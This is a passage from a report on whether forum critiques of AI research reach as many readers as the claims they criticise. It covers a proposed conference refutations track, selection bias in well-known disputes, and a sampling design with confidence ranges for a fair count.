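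Forum critics have one advantage, which is speed. FutureSearch answered CAIS within four days, while some people were still reading the announcement. There is faint evidence that speed could matter. In Nature, Science and Physical Review Letters, papers that received a letter in the year they came out gained fewer citations than expected, although Chen and colleagues warn that this may be noise.

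### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR give critiques more authority by creating a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewers and standards. A submission would have to address an influential paper's central claims, methods or assumptions, support its objections with evidence others can check, and help improve later research. Reviewers would reject nitpicking, and the criticized authors could take part in the review. The conference would link accepted critiques to the original papers.

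Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results couldn't be reproduced, but a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Another researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned version of its rival. He wrote this up only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Publishing a critique in a lesser-known venue may not help much. One in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it addressed, which was about why tiny changes to an image can fool a model.

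Schaeffer and colleagues consider several objections to a track for critiques. One is that the main conferences already accept good critiques, and gave an award to one showing that much of the apparent progress in a branch of reinforcement learning was doubtful. They answer that such papers have a harder time in review, because many reviewers don't care about the work under attack and a few helped write it. Another is that the track might attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope strict standards would keep out. A third is that refutations can be wrong. One team found errors in the experiments behind its recent refutation and had to revise its claims about the original method. Schaeffer and colleagues would deal with this through several rounds of review involving both sides.

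The letters also give a reason to doubt that a conference track would bring critiques many more readers. They already have review and the prestige of a famous journal, yet most people who cite the papers they criticize ignore them. A track could still make critiques more reliable and reward the people who write them. A link from the original paper might help more than prestige, since people who open the paper would see that a critique exists. arXiv's policy on comments requires a link only from the comment to the paper.

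The track would also miss much of what forum critics write about. ICLR accepted the "Hot Mess" paper, so a critique of it could qualify, but many people came across its claim in Anthropic's blog post or on X. AI 2027 was never a conference paper. A critic who waited for the next conference would also lose the advantage of speed.

### Why well-known disputes mislead

People are more likely to hear about a dispute if the critique reached many readers. Suppose forum users publish 200 critiques in a year, and 10 of them, or 5%, reach as many people as the work they criticize. Someone who collects examples from memory and web searches might find 8 of those 10, because newsletters and newspapers mentioned them, but only 12 of the other 190. In that collection, 8 of 20 critiques, or 40%, reach as many people as the work they criticize.

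The six disputes here have this problem, because each left enough traces outside the forums to follow. The typical critique may be a post with 15 karma that nobody linked to, which would leave little for a report on how critiques travel to cover.

Famous disputes can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. They usually involve famous claims, and as the popular retracted articles show, a correction has many more people to reach when the original had a huge audience. So well-known disputes overstate how many people a critique typically reaches, but they may make the gap between the critique's audience and the claim's look wider or narrower than usual. Working out the net effect would require looking at the disputes that stayed obscure.

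Part of this reflects critics' real preference for prominent targets, not a flaw in the sample. Chen and colleagues found that the average paper criticized in PNAS had more citations than about two thirds of comparable papers in the journal. titotal planned to ignore AI 2027 but critiqued it after it kept spreading, and Chan wrote about Apple's paper only after a tweet by Marcus. Any unbiased list of forum critiques will therefore include many whose targets were already popular.

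### What a fair count would involve

A fair count would start with a list of every post and comment that appeared on the two forums in a fixed period, such as one calendar year, and argued against a particular published claim. Crossposts would count once. There would be no minimum karma, since a threshold would bring back the bias towards critiques that people had noticed. Comments have to be included because some of the best objections to Palisade's first results were in one. Two people would decide separately whether each item counts as a critique, and they would publish how often they disagreed.

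The researchers would then draw 100 critiques at random. If several addressed the same claim, those critiques wouldn't be independent, much like the 103 articles in a single retraction notice. The researchers would have to allow for that in their margin of error.

Next, they would measure each claim and its critique at the same ages, perhaps one week, three months and one year after publication. If a claim came out in January and the critique in March, the critique would get its one-year count the following March, two months after the claim's. This avoids comparing an old paper with a rebuttal that has had less time to spread. They would need to collect the data as they go, because people delete posts and X doesn't show how many views a post had on an earlier date.

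Each row of the reach table would serve as a measure with its own result. A critique would match a claim on a row if it did at least as well as the claim there, and the researchers would have to fix this definition before seeing any numbers. They would leave out rows where both sides have zero, because otherwise the count would include many critiques of claims nobody had read. They should also record how many of the papers and articles that mention the claim after the critique came out mention the critique too, because a critique can be cited often but rarely by articles that cite the claim. In Hardwicke and colleagues' figures, the replication of the money study had 316 citations, but only 12 of the 57 articles that cited the study also cited the replication.

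Other people would read each claim, the critique and any reply, without seeing the reach figures, and judge whether the main objection held up, only a minor one did, or neither. This would be the hardest part. Ankel-Peters and Fiala surveyed economists on both sides of replications and found that they often couldn't agree on whether the original contribution still stood. The judges would also recognize famous disputes, even with the reach figures hidden. An "undecided" category would be better than forcing an answer. The researchers could then report separately how far sound and mistaken critiques travelled, which matters more than the overall rate.

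Suppose that 10 of the 100 critiques matched their targets on some measure. The best estimate of the true rate is 10%, but another random sample would give a somewhat different number. The usual 95% range runs from the lowest true rate at which 10 or more matches would turn up at least 2.5% of the time to the highest at which 10 or fewer would. Here that is about 5% to 18%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes:

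| Critiques in sample | Matches | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% to 46% |
| 40 | 4 | 3% to 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |

A sample of 100 could show that most critiques don't reach their targets, if that is the case, but it couldn't distinguish a rate of one in eighteen from one in six. If the judges found only 40 of the critiques sound and four of those matched, the range for sound critiques would be wider still, from 3% to 24%. Six disputes could establish little about the rate even if they had been picked at random, as the first row shows.

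Quadrupling the sample to 400 would roughly halve the width of the range, but the researchers would have to track 800 texts for a year and find people to judge 400 technical arguments. Hardwicke and colleagues needed six people to read and classify 604 articles, and these readers only had to decide whether each citation was favourable. A first count of 100 is probably the most a small team could do well.
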